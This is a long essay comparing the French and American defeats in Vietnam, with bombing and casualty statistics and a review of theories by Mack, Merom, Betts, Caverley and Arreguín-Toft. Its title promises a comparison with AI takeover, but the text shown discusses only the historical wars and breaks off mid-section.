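# Why France and the United States lost in Vietnam despite overwhelming firepower, and whether an AI takeover could fail the same way

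## Two wars in Vietnam, 1945 to 1975

From 1945 to 1954, Vietnamese communists fought and defeated France, which wanted to recover a colony. In a second war, which began as an insurgency in the late 1950s and ended in 1975, they outlasted the United States and overran its ally, South Vietnam. Both Western powers failed to achieve their aims, even though they had far more aircraft and ammunition than their opponent and, with their local allies, killed many more soldiers than they lost.

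### The course of the wars

France colonised Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, together known as Indochina, in the nineteenth century, and lost control of Vietnam to Japan in March 1945. When Japan surrendered that August, the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement under Ho Chi Minh, moved to take power, and on 2 September Ho declared Vietnam independent. French troops attacked in the south later that month. After more than a year of failed talks, the fighting spread to the north in December 1946. Goscha's *The French Indochina War in Northern Vietnam* treats what followed as several wars at once, including a colonial reconquest and a civil war between Vietnamese. In 1949 the French set up a non-communist Vietnamese state, whose army fought beside theirs.

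The communist victory in China in October 1949 changed the scale of the fighting. From 1950 China armed and trained a regular Viet Minh army, which grew to seven divisions, while the United States supplied the French. In May 1954 that army captured the French fortress at Dien Bien Phu. The Geneva Accords of July ended the war and divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel, pending elections planned for 1956 that never took place.

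The division created communist North Vietnam, with its capital at Hanoi, and American-backed South Vietnam, with its capital at Saigon. Ngo Dinh Diem became president of South Vietnam in 1955. Communist-led insurgents in the South took up arms against him in the late 1950s and formed the National Liberation Front as their political organisation in 1960; their enemies called them the Viet Cong. President John Kennedy raised the number of American military personnel in the country from about 1,000 to some 16,000. South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed Diem in November 1963, and seven governments held office in Saigon in 1964 alone (Kort, 2017, *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*). Meanwhile, North Vietnam sent more of its regular troops south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of routes that ran mostly through Laos.

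In March 1965, with South Vietnam close to collapse, President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North and landed the first American combat troops. At the end of January 1968, the communists attacked towns and cities across the South in the Tet Offensive. They suffered very heavy losses, but the offensive shook American confidence in the war. Richard Nixon, president from 1969, withdrew American troops while arming South Vietnam to fight alone, a policy he called Vietnamization. North Vietnam invaded with regular divisions in 1972, but South Vietnamese troops stopped them with American air support. Under the Paris accords of January 1973, the last American troops left, while North Vietnamese troops already in the South stayed. Hanoi attacked again in 1975, this time without facing American bombers, and its army took Saigon on 30 April. Nalty's *An Uncommon War* counts the second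 war from the American training mission of December 1954, which makes it just over twenty years long.

### The imbalance in firepower

The Pentagon repeatedly gave Congress wrong figures for its bombing of Indochina, partly because officers had falsified the records of secret raids on Cambodia. Raymond Furlong, an air force general, eventually supervised studies that reconstructed the figures month by month. Moïse, in *The War in Numbers* (2024), considers these the best statistics now available on the American air war and compares them with those for the Second World War.

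| Where the bombs fell | Tons |
|---|---|
| South Vietnam, 1964–73 | 3,202,952 |
| Laos, 1964–73 | 2,093,300 |
| North Vietnam, 1964–73 | 880,108 |
| Cambodia, 1969–73 | 539,129 |
| **All Indochina** | **6,715,489** |
| Europe, Second World War (American and British) | 2,770,540 |
| Pacific, Second World War (American) | 583,962 |

The Indochina total is twice the two Second World War figures combined. Nearly half of it fell on South Vietnam, which the United States was defending, because communist troops directly threatened American ones there. North Vietnam, the enemy state, received about an eighth.

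Other histories, including *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), give a total of eight million tons. The totals differ mostly because the authors count different things. Kort's total is also about eight million, but it includes tonnage dropped by South Vietnamese and other allied aircraft. He attributes about 82 percent of it, or some 6.6 million tons, to the Americans. Moïse's figures cover only American fighter-bombers and B-52 heavy bombers, and leave out most or all of what helicopters, gunships and cargo planes dropped.

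American troop strength in South Vietnam rose from 23,300 at the end of 1964 to 485,600 at the end of 1967, and peaked at 543,000 in April 1969. Those numbers exclude the crews on ships off the coast and at the bases in Thailand, Okinawa and Guam that handled much of the bombing. South Vietnam had another 643,000 men on its rolls at the end of 1967. Some were "ghost" soldiers, who did not exist but whose pay commanders pocketed. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, thought ghosts might make up a tenth of the force.

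Communist strength in the South is much harder to establish. In the summer of 1967 American intelligence analysts were heading towards an estimate of well over 400,000, including part-time village militia and political workers, while the official figure was 297,000. If the higher estimate is roughly right, the United States and South Vietnam outnumbered their enemy by less than three to one, a modest margin for armies that also had to guard cities, roads and bases. Their advantage in weapons was much greater. Only they had aircraft over the battlefields of South Vietnam, and on the ground they usually had heavier guns and far more ammunition.

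France fought on a smaller scale than the United States. Its Expeditionary Corps grew from about 53,000 men in January 1946 to 110,245 in March 1948 and 204,000 in January 1954, excluding local auxiliaries, according to *Expeditionary Corps*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) historical dictionary of the Indochina War. Almost two thirds of these soldiers were not French nationals. They came from North and West Africa, the Foreign Legion and, above all, Indochina. In July 1954 the French air force had 388 aircraft in the theatre, about a fifth of its total, according to UQAM's *Air Force, France*. The United States had lent France nearly all of its fleet there, according to the US Department of Defense. By that year, American money covered almost 80 percent of the cost of the war, according to UQAM's *Aid, American*.

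American deliveries give a rough idea of the scale of French bombing. By January 1953 the French had received almost 2,500 artillery pieces, 160 fighters, 41 light bombers and 93,000 bombs, according to US Foreign Policy Perspective's *France (location: Indochina) 1950-54*, a secondary source. If each bomb had weighed a thousand pounds, the total would have been about 46,500 tons, or about three weeks of American bombing at the 1967 pace.

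This was still a great deal of firepower against an army with almost no anti-aircraft guns. In January 1951 the Viet Minh commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, sent regular regiments head-on against French positions at Vinh Yen, on the edge of the Red River Delta near Hanoi. French artillery, machine guns and napalm broke the attack, and Goscha writes that as many as 6,000 of Giap's men may have died. Two more offensives against the delta failed that spring and summer. The major exception was Dien Bien Phu, where the Viet Minh had better artillery than the French and won.

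### The dead

The totals differ widely in quality, and the best ones belong to the armies that lost.

| Force | Military dead | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| French Union, 1945–54 | 92,800 (official) or 112,032 (Bodin) | Broadly accurate |
| Viet Minh, 1945–54 | Perhaps 300,000 | Weak; estimates run from 175,000 to 500,000 |
| United States | 58,022, of whom 47,322 in combat | Good |
| South Vietnam, 1965–72 | 171,331, combat only | Reasonable but incomplete |
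| North Vietnam and Viet Cong | 851,000 (American claim, combat only, 1965–72) or 1.1 million plus 300,000 missing (Hanoi) | Rough |

The numbers for the French war come from UQAM's *Casualties, Indochina War*. The two French Union totals differ mainly because the historian Michel Bodin also counted men who died in Viet Minh prison camps. Only 18,015 people in his total of 112,032, about one in six, were soldiers from France itself, and nearly two thirds were Indochinese, most of them Vietnamese. The communist government never published its own losses for those years. The highest estimate, 500,000, apparently includes civilians and seems to come from the memoirs of one Viet Minh officer, who did not explain how he reached it.

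In the American war, the count of American dead is reliable to within small differences of definition. The South Vietnamese figure leaves out everyone who died of disease or accident and everyone who died after 1972, so the true number is well above 171,000. Hanoi's totals conflict. One gives 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, while UQAM cites a government figure of 842,405, which apparently includes the missing. Historians still argue about how much American officers inflated their counts of enemy bodies, but there is little doubt about the order of magnitude of communist deaths. Moïse puts communist military deaths at roughly twenty times the American number, and at more than twice the American and South Vietnamese losses combined. His tables cover only soldiers, so they exclude civilian deaths, many of them caused by American bombing in the South.

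### The limits Washington set

Historians usually class Vietnam as a limited war for the United States, and it was limited in its aims and area. Johnson never allowed a large-scale ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. He also forbade any military action that threatened North Vietnam's survival, or that China or the Soviet Union might see as threatening it. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* attributes these limits mainly to the Korean War, in which China had sent its army against the Americans. Johnson feared that China would intervene again, and feared even more that the Soviet Union would enter the war and that it might turn nuclear. He also wanted to keep the attention of Congress and the public on the Great Society, his programme of social reform. Unable to invade the North, American commanders placed much of their hope in killing communist soldiers in the South faster than Hanoi and the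 Viet Cong could replace them, a strategy known as attrition.

The second set of limits applied to manpower. President Harry Truman had called up large numbers of reservists for Korea and drafted at least 438,000 men in each year from 1951 to 1953. The Vietnam War draft peaked under Johnson at 382,010 men in 1966 and took fewer than 300,000 in every other year, although by 1968 the United States had 63 percent more twenty-year-old men than in 1951. In July 1965 the Defense Department believed Johnson had agreed to mobilise large numbers of reservists and National Guardsmen, but he changed his mind. After Tet, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked to raise the force in Vietnam from 506,000 to about 732,000. Johnson mobilised 24,500 reservists, and the force ended the year at about 537,000. Most of the Americans who served in Vietnam had volunteered for the military,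 and conscripts made up 34 percent of the combat dead. France had set a stricter limit and sent no conscripts to Indochina.

Compared with other limited wars, however, the American effort was enormous. The United States kept fewer than 300,000 troops in Korea for most of that war, and the Soviet Union is thought to have had about 115,000 in Afghanistan, on its own border, in the 1980s. The bombing had few limits except over the North, and even there the public announcements could mislead. On 31 March 1968 Johnson told the country that he was substantially reducing the level of hostilities. He narrowed the area that American aircraft could strike in the North, but they dropped more bombs inside it. Moïse shows that in April the tonnage dropped on North Vietnam almost doubled, and the total for Indochina rose from 97,642 tons to 112,913, the largest monthly increase of Johnson's presidency.

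So the United States limited how many troops it sent and where they could fight, but it used explosives heavily. Scholars have long disagreed about whether those limits lost it the war, and their dispute is part of the larger question of why the side that could destroy more lost both wars.

The simplest explanation is that France and the United States had less at stake than the Vietnamese communists did, and stopped fighting when the war was no longer worth it to them. Other accounts credit the communists' strategy of people's war, which mobilised the population for a long struggle and aimed to exhaust the opponent's will before defeating its army. Revisionist historians hold that the American war was justified and winnable, and blame the defeat on the limits that Johnson imposed. Orthodox historians consider the war unwinnable or mistaken from the start, largely because the government in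 Saigon never had enough popular support. Some accounts put most weight on Soviet and Chinese arms, and on the neighbouring territory where communist troops could rest and resupply. Others hold that the outcome was decided in Paris and Washington, where voters and legislators lost patience with the war. Historians also disagree over whether South Vietnam fell in 1975, two years after American troops had left, because of its own weakness or because it had lost American support.

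## The view that the side with less at stake gives up first

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men, but after 1946 it lost the country with an army more than ten times as large. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the political scientist Andrew Mack tried to explain reversals of this kind. He thought insurgents now survived because they had learned to avoid fighting on the great power's terms. He was more interested in why the stronger power withdrew, which he attributed to how much each side stood to lose.

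### Mack's argument

He starts from the premise that only one side could invade the other. The Viet Minh, and later Hanoi, could not land troops in France or the United States, so no defeat in Indochina could threaten either country's existence. For the same reason, the insurgents could not win by destroying their opponent's capacity to fight. If they wiped out an army in the field, Paris or Washington could raise and send another. At its peak, the American force in Vietnam was only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. Politics prevented Washington from sending more, so the insurgents had to wear down its political ability to continue.

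For the great power, then, the war is limited. Its government cannot mobilise the whole country and sees no need to, since it expects to win with its superior weapons. In a war for survival, such as Britain's against Nazi Germany, the armed forces get what they need and few people object. In a limited war, they must compete for money, men and attention with government departments, interest groups and voters who want other things. A quick victory, as in the nineteenth-century colonial conquests, ends the war before this competition matters much. In a long war, taxes and prices rise, the government may need a draft, and people ask what the sacrifice is for.

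Mack argues that soldiers, too, are less willing to fight when less is at stake. He contrasts the mutinies, desertions and murders of over-zealous officers among American troops in the last years in Vietnam with how well Americans fought in the Second World War. He explains moral protest in a similar way. The firebombing of Dresden caused no outrage in Britain, while napalm and defoliants in Vietnam caused a great deal in the United States. He thinks people question a war's methods less when they believe their own survival depends on winning it, not that the British were more callous.

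In Mack's account, deaths and lost equipment matter strategically only when they cause political trouble at home. The quarrel over the war then adds to the trouble by taking up time that politicians want for other business. Mack thinks leaders give up because the balance of political forces turns against the war until they have no choice, not because they change their minds. A commander who spreads his forces out to hold territory exposes them to attack, but concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. Reinforcements would solve this problem, but they add to the political trouble at home and so can speed up the turn against the war.

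Foreign occupation gives rival insurgent groups a common enemy and makes it easier for their leaders to demand sacrifices. To win, the insurgents need to keep inflicting losses and remain visibly undefeated. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." One of Mack's main examples is Algeria, where the French army destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up within four years, and the army's use of torture in Algiers had helped to turn people in France against the war.

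### Washington and Hanoi

Richard Betts, then at the Brookings Institution, applied similar reasoning to Vietnam in a published comment on Mueller (1980), *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*. The political scientist John Mueller had argued that communist losses were almost without precedent in modern wars. Betts agreed but thought the argument was incomplete, since all that mattered was whether the communists could endure longer than the Americans.

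Betts describes the American interest in Vietnam as relative. Washington wanted to contain communism, but Southeast Asia ranked well below Europe, the only region whose defence could have drawn an unlimited American effort. Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country and wanted it back. Betts suggests that such a goal may be close to absolute, keeping its value as the suffering increases. The communists suffered far more in the war than the Americans did, but they were making an unlimited effort against a limited one, which led to years of stalemate.

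Betts also prefers to speak of "bending points", at which a government modifies its ambitions without abandoning them. After Tet, Washington stopped raising its troop numbers and began to hand the fighting over to Saigon. The communists, who had lost much of the Viet Cong's organisation, avoided large battles and waited. Both sides bent again to reach the 1973 Paris accords. Hanoi postponed its victory, and Washington let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, a concession Mueller dates to before the 1972 invasion. The United States finally broke when Congress barred further military action and cut aid to Saigon, while Hanoi, as far as Betts can tell, only ever changed when it planned to win.

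### Casualties and brutality

Mack's argument applies to any great power fighting a limited war abroad. Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) narrows it to democracies, and argues that they fail because they cannot bring themselves to use as much violence as victory would require. To win a ground war, a government needs its citizens to accept both the deaths of their own soldiers and the brutality of those soldiers towards others. More of one can make up for less of the other. An army that terrorises villages may lose fewer men than one that patrols them carefully, but in a democracy the terror provokes opposition at home.

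A democracy fails in this way only when three conditions are met. The government must depend heavily on its citizens, above all for soldiers. A liberal minority, drawn largely from the educated middle class, must reject the casualties or methods the government thinks necessary. And this minority must have enough influence, through the press, protest and elections, to change policy. This takes time, because casualties have to mount and reports of brutality have to reach home. Merom built the argument mainly on the French in Algeria and the Israelis in Lebanon, and turned to Vietnam in his conclusion.

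The first Vietnam war fits Merom's account poorly. France fought the war largely with colonial and foreign troops and, by the end, with American money. The French government gave up even though it depended on its citizens far less than Merom's first condition requires.

Other wars also make it doubtful that democracy is the main cause. That explanation is an old one, and Engelhardt (1992), in *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling as saying in 1981 that Khrushchev had been right to think democracies too soft for such wars. Mack accepted that dictatorships can suppress protest and hide casualties, but he expected their ruling elites to have the same quarrel over costs. His example was Portugal, then a dictatorship fighting three wars in Africa, whose younger officials saw their country's future in Europe. After he finished the article, a coup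 in the spring of 1974 overthrew the regime, and the new government soon stopped insisting on keeping the colonies. The Soviet Union, another dictatorship, withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989.

### The argument as an inequality

Suppose that each side stops fighting when its total losses reach some limit, its cost tolerance. Dividing this limit by its monthly losses gives the number of months it can last. The weaker side outlasts the stronger if its number is higher, which is the same as saying:

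**weak side's tolerance ÷ strong side's tolerance > weak side's losses ÷ strong side's losses**

The weaker side can therefore lose ten soldiers for every one it kills and still win, as long as it will accept more than ten times the losses its opponent will. The table gives an example with invented death tolls.

| Case | Weaker side lasts | Stronger side lasts | Stops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 months | 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 months | Stronger |
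| Both sides' losses double | 100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50 months | 5,000 ÷ 200 = 25 months | Stronger |
| Only the weaker side's losses rise, threefold | 100,000 ÷ 3,000 = 33 months | 5,000 ÷ 100 = 50 months | Weaker |
| An ally takes over three quarters of the stronger side's losses | 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 months | 5,000 ÷ 25 = 200 months | Weaker |
| The stronger side halves its tolerance | 100,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100 months | 2,500 ÷ 100 = 25 months | Stronger |

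In the starting case, the tolerance ratio is 20 and the loss ratio is 10, so the stronger side gives up after 50 months, when it has lost 5,000 men and its enemy 50,000. If fighting harder doubles both sides' monthly losses, the stronger side still gives up first, in half the time. To avoid this, it has to raise the enemy's losses faster than its own, as American commanders hoped to do through attrition, or shift its own losses to someone else, as Nixon tried to do with Vietnamization.

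The weaker side can also change the ratio by fighting less. A great power pays for an army abroad whether or not that army sees combat. Suppose we count money and political trouble as if they were deaths, and half of the stronger side's 100 losses a month come from keeping its army there. If the weaker side halves the fighting, its own losses fall to 500 a month and it can last 200 months. The stronger side's losses fall only to 75 a month, and it can last 67 months. The loss ratio drops from 10 to 1 to less than 7 to 1. This is why being able to choose when to fight helps insurgents so much.

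Tolerance can also change during a war, as in the last row, and Mueller thinks American tolerance did. After late 1965, the Indonesian communists suffered a disaster and China turned inward during its Cultural Revolution, so a communist victory in South Vietnam looked less likely to spread across the region. South Vietnam therefore mattered less to Washington, even as the war grew more expensive.

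The inequality assumes that neither side can simply destroy the other's army or occupy its territory. It also leaves out America's ally, South Vietnam. Betts considers Saigon's stakes comparable to Hanoi's, and the South Vietnamese government could not go home as the Americans did. At best, then, the inequality explains why the Americans left, but not why that government collapsed two years later, in 1975.

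### How well the view predicts who wins

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, studied 40 international wars and found that the side more willing to suffer usually lost, which is evidence against the view that this willingness usually decides wars. In a passage that Mueller quotes, Rosen puts the odds at 60 to 40 in favour of the side that is stronger but less willing to suffer.

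That result counts against the blunt claim that the side with less at stake gives up first, but it is consistent with the inequality, since a strong side can inflict losses fast enough to offset its lower tolerance. The evidence is also thin. Even if all 40 wars had set strength against tolerance, the split would have been 24 to 16, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in four. Mack distrusted large comparisons because they mix wars between equals with wars like Vietnam, and he thought there were too few wars like Vietnam to study statistically on their own.

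The stronger side's aim may matter more. *War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) argues that the relative importance of military strength and resolve depends on that aim. A strong state can seize territory by force alone, but if it wants an enemy to change its behaviour, the enemy has to decide to comply, so resolve matters more. The paper argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate what victory will take when they need the enemy to comply.

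Her later results fit this, according to a summary of her research, the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*. When major powers intervened for aims they could achieve by brute force, they succeeded 75 percent of the time, and the interventions lasted 15 months on average. When the aim depended on the target's compliance, they eventually succeeded in less than half of cases, and the average length was 36 months. The American war was of the second kind because, without an invasion of the North, the United States needed Hanoi to decide to stop sending troops south. These differences do not prove that unequal stakes caused them, since governments may pursue aims that require compliance against more stubborn opponents, or in places where their armies are less effective.

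Mack's forecasts had mixed results. He expected the Portuguese wars to end in withdrawal, and they did. In 1974 he thought a British withdrawal from Northern Ireland was becoming a serious possibility, because the Irish Republican Army remained undefeated and opposition was growing in England. Britain stayed even though its public had little at stake, and the IRA ended its campaign in 2005 with Northern Ireland still in the United Kingdom.

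A public may put up with a long war partly because most voters bear little of its cost. *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2009) describes this as moral hazard, the tendency to accept more risk when someone else bears the cost. When a government shifts the costs of war away from the average voter, that voter may prefer to fight with expensive weapons rather than large numbers of soldiers, even against guerrillas, where such weapons work badly. This lowers the chance of winning, but also the voter's share of the cost. Caverley uses this to explain why the United States relied so heavily on firepower in Vietnam under Johnson. The more usual explanation is that the army's habits and culture kept it from adapting.

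In the inequality, this way of fighting raises the number of months the stronger side will last, but it can also reduce the damage to the enemy. The war can then go on for years without either side reaching its limit. Caverley's voters are therefore almost the opposite of Merom's, who turn against the war because its human toll affects them.

But the generals and the voters could both have wanted a firepower-heavy war, so the strategy alone cannot show whose preference produced it. In a later exchange, Caverley (2010) argues in *Explaining U.S. Military Strategy in Vietnam* that the essential test is the rare cases where civilians and soldiers disagreed. He maintains that the Johnson administration rejected officials' proposals for pacification methods that needed more manpower. *Who Lost Vietnam?*, a reply in the same journal, disputes his reading of the historical evidence. Johnson was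 more willing to use explosives than to call up reservists, which fits Caverley's theory, but the draft meant that voters were hardly shielded from the war's burdens.

### Whether stakes can be measured

The most damaging objection is that the argument may be circular. If the only evidence that Hanoi cared more is that Hanoi won, its greater stakes explain nothing. Merom calls this a "tautological trap", and putting real numbers into the inequality shows how easy it is to fall into. The Americans stopped first and, by Moïse's estimate, had lost about a twentieth as many soldiers as the communists, so the inequality implies that the communists' tolerance for losses was more than twenty times as high. But this figure comes entirely from the losses and the outcome. If Hanoi had given up in 1969, the same method would have produced a lower figure and explained that outcome equally well.

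Merom adds cases in which high stakes did not bring victory. Rebels against ancient empires often risked extermination, and they seem to have lost more often than modern insurgents, who usually risk less. In his judgement, the Kurds and Tibetans have suffered more than the Algerians did, but they have not won independence. Several peoples under Soviet rule demanded independence only when the system was collapsing. He concludes that people adjust what they fight for, and how hard, to their chances of success. If so, motivation depends partly on the balance of power and cannot be a separate cause.

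Mack admitted that "interest" was too vague to measure well, and he offered his argument as a framework for case studies rather than a model to test. But anyone can check parts of the framework before a war ends, such as which side could invade the other and how much of its population the stronger side had mobilised. Johnson's decision on the reserves in 1965 already showed that he was not treating Vietnam as a war for national survival. Sullivan's war aims are also useful because governments often state them at the start. Leaders' statements about their resolve are much weaker evidence, because both sides promised to persist. Johnson said, "We will not grow tired," and Ho Chi Minh promised in 1966 to fight for twenty years if necessary.

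A defender of Mack could also answer the Tibetan example by saying that his theory applies only when the stronger side has little at stake, and Beijing regards Tibet as part of China. Mack used similar reasoning for Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Moscow feared losing its hold on Eastern Europe and crushed resistance quickly. This is reasonable, but if scholars can decide after each war how much the stronger side cared, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

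The checkable facts also fit this view poorly in Hanoi's case, because the war did not threaten North Vietnam's existence. Johnson was not trying to destroy the country, and Mueller points out that its leaders could have stopped at any time and kept the North. Japan in 1945 had no such option, yet it surrendered after losing a smaller share of its population in battle. The war was much closer to a fight for existence for the Viet Cong, who lived in the territory at stake. Frederick Brown of the State Department, who also commented on Mueller's article, replied that unification defined North Vietnam's national purpose. He may be right, but Hanoi's stake then depends on what its leaders believed, which is much harder to measure than who could invade whom.

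The view is therefore more convincing about the Americans than about their enemy. Washington could leave without endangering the United States, and its conduct showed early on that there were limits to what it would sacrifice to stay. Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting is harder to explain by its stakes alone. However strongly it wanted unification, it still had to recruit soldiers, hide them and get them to fight again after a defeat. Mack assumed that the insurgents would not lose and did not explain how they avoided it.

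## The view that the communists' strategy and organisation decided the wars

Many accounts credit the victories over France and the United States to people's war, the Chinese and Vietnamese communists' name for their method of avoiding battle while still replacing their dead. An army that loses most open battles can outlast a stronger one only if it can do both. On this view, the French and Americans could destroy almost any unit they found, but they could not find enough of them, and the party still ran the villages after the troops moved on.

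### A war in three stages

Mao Zedong set out the doctrine in *On Protracted War* (1938), lectures he gave less than a year into Japan's invasion of China. He was arguing against both Chinese who thought the country was doomed and those who expected a quick victory. Japan was much stronger, but Mao thought it was too small and too short of men and money to sustain a long war. He concluded that China had to prolong the war, which he expected to pass through three stages.

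| Stage | Japan | China | Expected effect on Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Advances and takes cities | Gives up ground, fighting mainly with mobile regular units | Losses and costs mount, and the first war-weariness appears |
| Stalemate | Garrisons what it has taken | Wages guerrilla war behind Japanese lines and builds new armies | Troops are tied down, and homesickness and anti-war feeling spread |
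| Counter-offensive | Retreats | Attacks with regular armies, eventually against fixed positions | Defeat, helped by foreign powers and by changes inside Japan |

Mao planned from the beginning for the war to strain Japan's home front. He expected the first stage alone to cause hundreds of thousands of Japanese casualties and cost Japan more than ten billion yen, and he thought these losses would cause discontent there. But he wrote that China could not win the last stage by its own strength, and would also need foreign help and changes in Japan. That stage was never tested, because Japan surrendered to the Allies in 1945 while its army still held much of China.

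Truong Chinh, the general secretary of the Vietnamese party, adapted Mao's theory in *The Resistance Will Win* (1947), which has separate chapters on military, political, economic and cultural struggle. Frank Jones of the US Army War College points out two departures from Mao. China's vast size had been central to Mao's argument, but Truong Chinh thought a small country could also hold secure bases. He also put more weight on opinion in France and the rest of the world. He thought a long war would demoralise the French public, turn foreign opinion against France and give other French colonies time to rebel, forcing France to spread its army more thinly.

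The Viet Minh also had to start differently from Mao, who could give regular units the main role in his first stage because China already had a large army. Their own army was small and new, so they began with guerrilla war and built up to larger operations. In *People's War, People's Army* (1961), Giap describes the long war as a necessity: "We did not have any other way." He told his troops to avoid losses even if that meant giving up ground.

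Giap also describes how guerrilla war was supposed to produce a regular army. From 1948 the French scattered their forces across thousands of small posts to control the countryside. Giap broke up some of his regular units into independent companies and sent them behind French lines, where they attacked posts and protected the party's village committees. As local guerrillas became able to do this work, he could regroup the companies into larger units. By early 1953, he claims, the party's guerrilla bases covered nearly two thirds of the villages behind French lines in the North. As the winning commander he may have exaggerated, but the French did have great difficulty holding the Red River Delta outside the main towns and roads.

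The doctrine was much vaguer about when to move from one stage to the next. Truong Chinh left this to the leaders' judgement, and by 1951 he believed it was time to prepare the counter-offensive. The French defeated Giap's attacks on the delta that year, beginning with the one at Vinh Yen. Jones blames Giap's tactics and thinks Giap then learned to follow the strategy properly. But if every defeat is blamed on a commander for moving too early or fighting badly, no defeat can count against the doctrine. In his own summary of the war, Giap mentions the delta offensives without saying that they failed.

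### Joining political and armed struggle

Mao ranked political mobilisation above weapons. He thought soldiers and civilians had to know what the war was for and see a programme that affected their own lives, and that the party had to keep explaining both throughout the war. Most Vietnamese were peasants, so for Giap the programme was mainly about land. At first the Vietnamese party only cut rents and interest and shared out land confiscated from the French and from "traitors", to keep other landlords neutral. In 1953 it turned to full land reform, which Giap says gave the army and the people new enthusiasm. He admits to "errors" but does not describe them. The campaign killed thousands, many of them wrongly accused, and the party apologised for it in 1956.

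Giap's later *National Liberation War in Viet Nam* treats the combination of armed and political struggle as the essence of the method. Soldiers were expected to know the local organisers' aims and help achieve them. When a unit drove the government's police out of a village, organisers could set up a committee there, and the committee could then supply the unit with food, information and recruits. The armed forces had three levels: part-time village militia, regional troops and a regular army. If the regular army lost a battle, the militia and the committees could survive and help rebuild it.

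### The party in Long An

Jeffrey Race, who had served in Vietnam as an American army officer, studied how the village organisation described in Giap's book worked in practice in Long An, a rice-growing province just south of Saigon. For *War Comes to Long An* (1972) he interviewed government officials, villagers and communist defectors, and read captured party documents. He concluded that the communists had won most of the countryside there by early 1965, before any American combat troops arrived.

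Land was a large part of why villagers supported the communists. During the French war, the Viet Minh had given absent landlords' land to the tenants who farmed it. Diem's government let the owners collect rent again. Its land reform allowed them to keep up to 100 hectares each, far more than a family could farm, and charged tenants for the land they received. When the party returned to a village, it handed out land again. Families that received it had a strong reason to help keep the government out, since the landlord was likely to come back with the soldiers. Jeffrey Race thought such incentives worked better than government aid, which a family could accept without taking any risk for Saigon.

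The party taxed the better-off at higher rates than the poor. It recruited its local leaders from poorer peasants and promoted them, while senior posts on the government side usually required schooling that few peasants had. It also offered young men a way to avoid Saigon's draft, which could send them to a distant part of the country. As village guerrillas they could stay near their families, at least until the party began drafting men for its larger units. Party members had to criticise their own and each other's conduct at regular meetings.

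The party also killed people, though in the late 1950s its leaders held back from armed struggle while Diem's police arrested or killed many of its members. In early 1960 it began a campaign of assassination in Long An against local officials and suspected informers, and many surviving officials fled or stopped sleeping in their villages. Saigon still had far more soldiers in the province, but fewer people were willing to give them information. Race argues that the government measured security by the number of troops and posts, while the party tried to shift the loyalties of the people who lived around those posts.

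This is strong evidence about how a weakly armed movement could take over a province, although Long An had many tenant farmers and other provinces may have differed. It is much weaker evidence about how the war ended. The village organisation suffered badly in and after 1968, and from 1970 Saigon gave many tenants the land they farmed. If the party's hold on the villages had decided the war, these setbacks should have made its position much worse. Instead, North Vietnam's regular army conquered the South in 1975.

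### Hanoi's attempts to win quickly

Historians who have worked with Vietnamese sources describe communist leaders who repeatedly tried to win quickly, although the theory of people's war makes them look exceptionally patient.

After the Geneva Accords, Hanoi expected to gain the South without another war. According to Citizendium's *Vietnamese Communist grand strategy*, the party thought it would win the promised elections or, if they were never held, that a popular uprising would bring down Diem's government with at most some paramilitary help. When neither happened, the leaders disagreed about what to do. Pierre Asselin's *Hanoi's Road to the Vietnam War* (2013) describes one group that wanted to build up the North first and avoid provoking the United States, and another that put liberating the South first. The second group gathered around Le Duan, who had led the party in the South and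 became the party's first secretary in 1960. This group prevailed in December 1963, a few weeks after Diem's death, when the Central Committee decided to seek victory in the South before the Americans could intervene in force.

This nearly worked, until Johnson sent the troops that Hanoi had hoped to forestall.

Lien-Hang Nguyen's *Hanoi's War* (2012) follows the same leaders through the American war. Le Duan and his ally Le Duc Tho sidelined Ho Chi Minh and Giap, and in 1967 they arrested officials whom they accused of opposing the party line, including some close to Giap. Le Duan favoured a "general offensive and general uprising", in which attacks on the cities would set off a mass revolt and bring down the government in Saigon. Giap doubted that the time was right and was in Eastern Europe when the Tet Offensive began. People in the cities did not revolt. In 1972 Hanoi tried again, this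 time with tanks and regular divisions, and failed to bring down the Saigon government.

After each failure, Hanoi returned to a long war. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) quotes the historian George Herring, who wrote that by 1969, after Tet, Hanoi had sharply reduced the fighting in the South and brought some of its troops home because it expected American opinion to force Nixon out eventually. Hanoi was patient, as the doctrine recommends, but partly because Le Duan's quicker plans had failed. The most important party records remain closed, so historians know more about which side won these disputes than about what was said in them.

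The offensives of 1968 and 1972 weaken the claim that superior strategy won the war. Hanoi and the Viet Cong lost enormous numbers of soldiers in them, which Giap had warned against in his book. To win after mistakes on this scale, they must have had some other means of surviving them, such as a large supply of young men, weapons from abroad, or leaders whom voters could not remove.

### Arreguín-Toft's general theory

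Arreguín-Toft tried to show that the match between the two sides' strategies affects the outcome of all wars between unequal opponents. He calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will. A strong side can attack directly, by fighting the enemy's army, or indirectly, through what he calls barbarism, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. A weak side can defend directly, by trying to stop the attack with its army, or indirectly, through guerrilla war.

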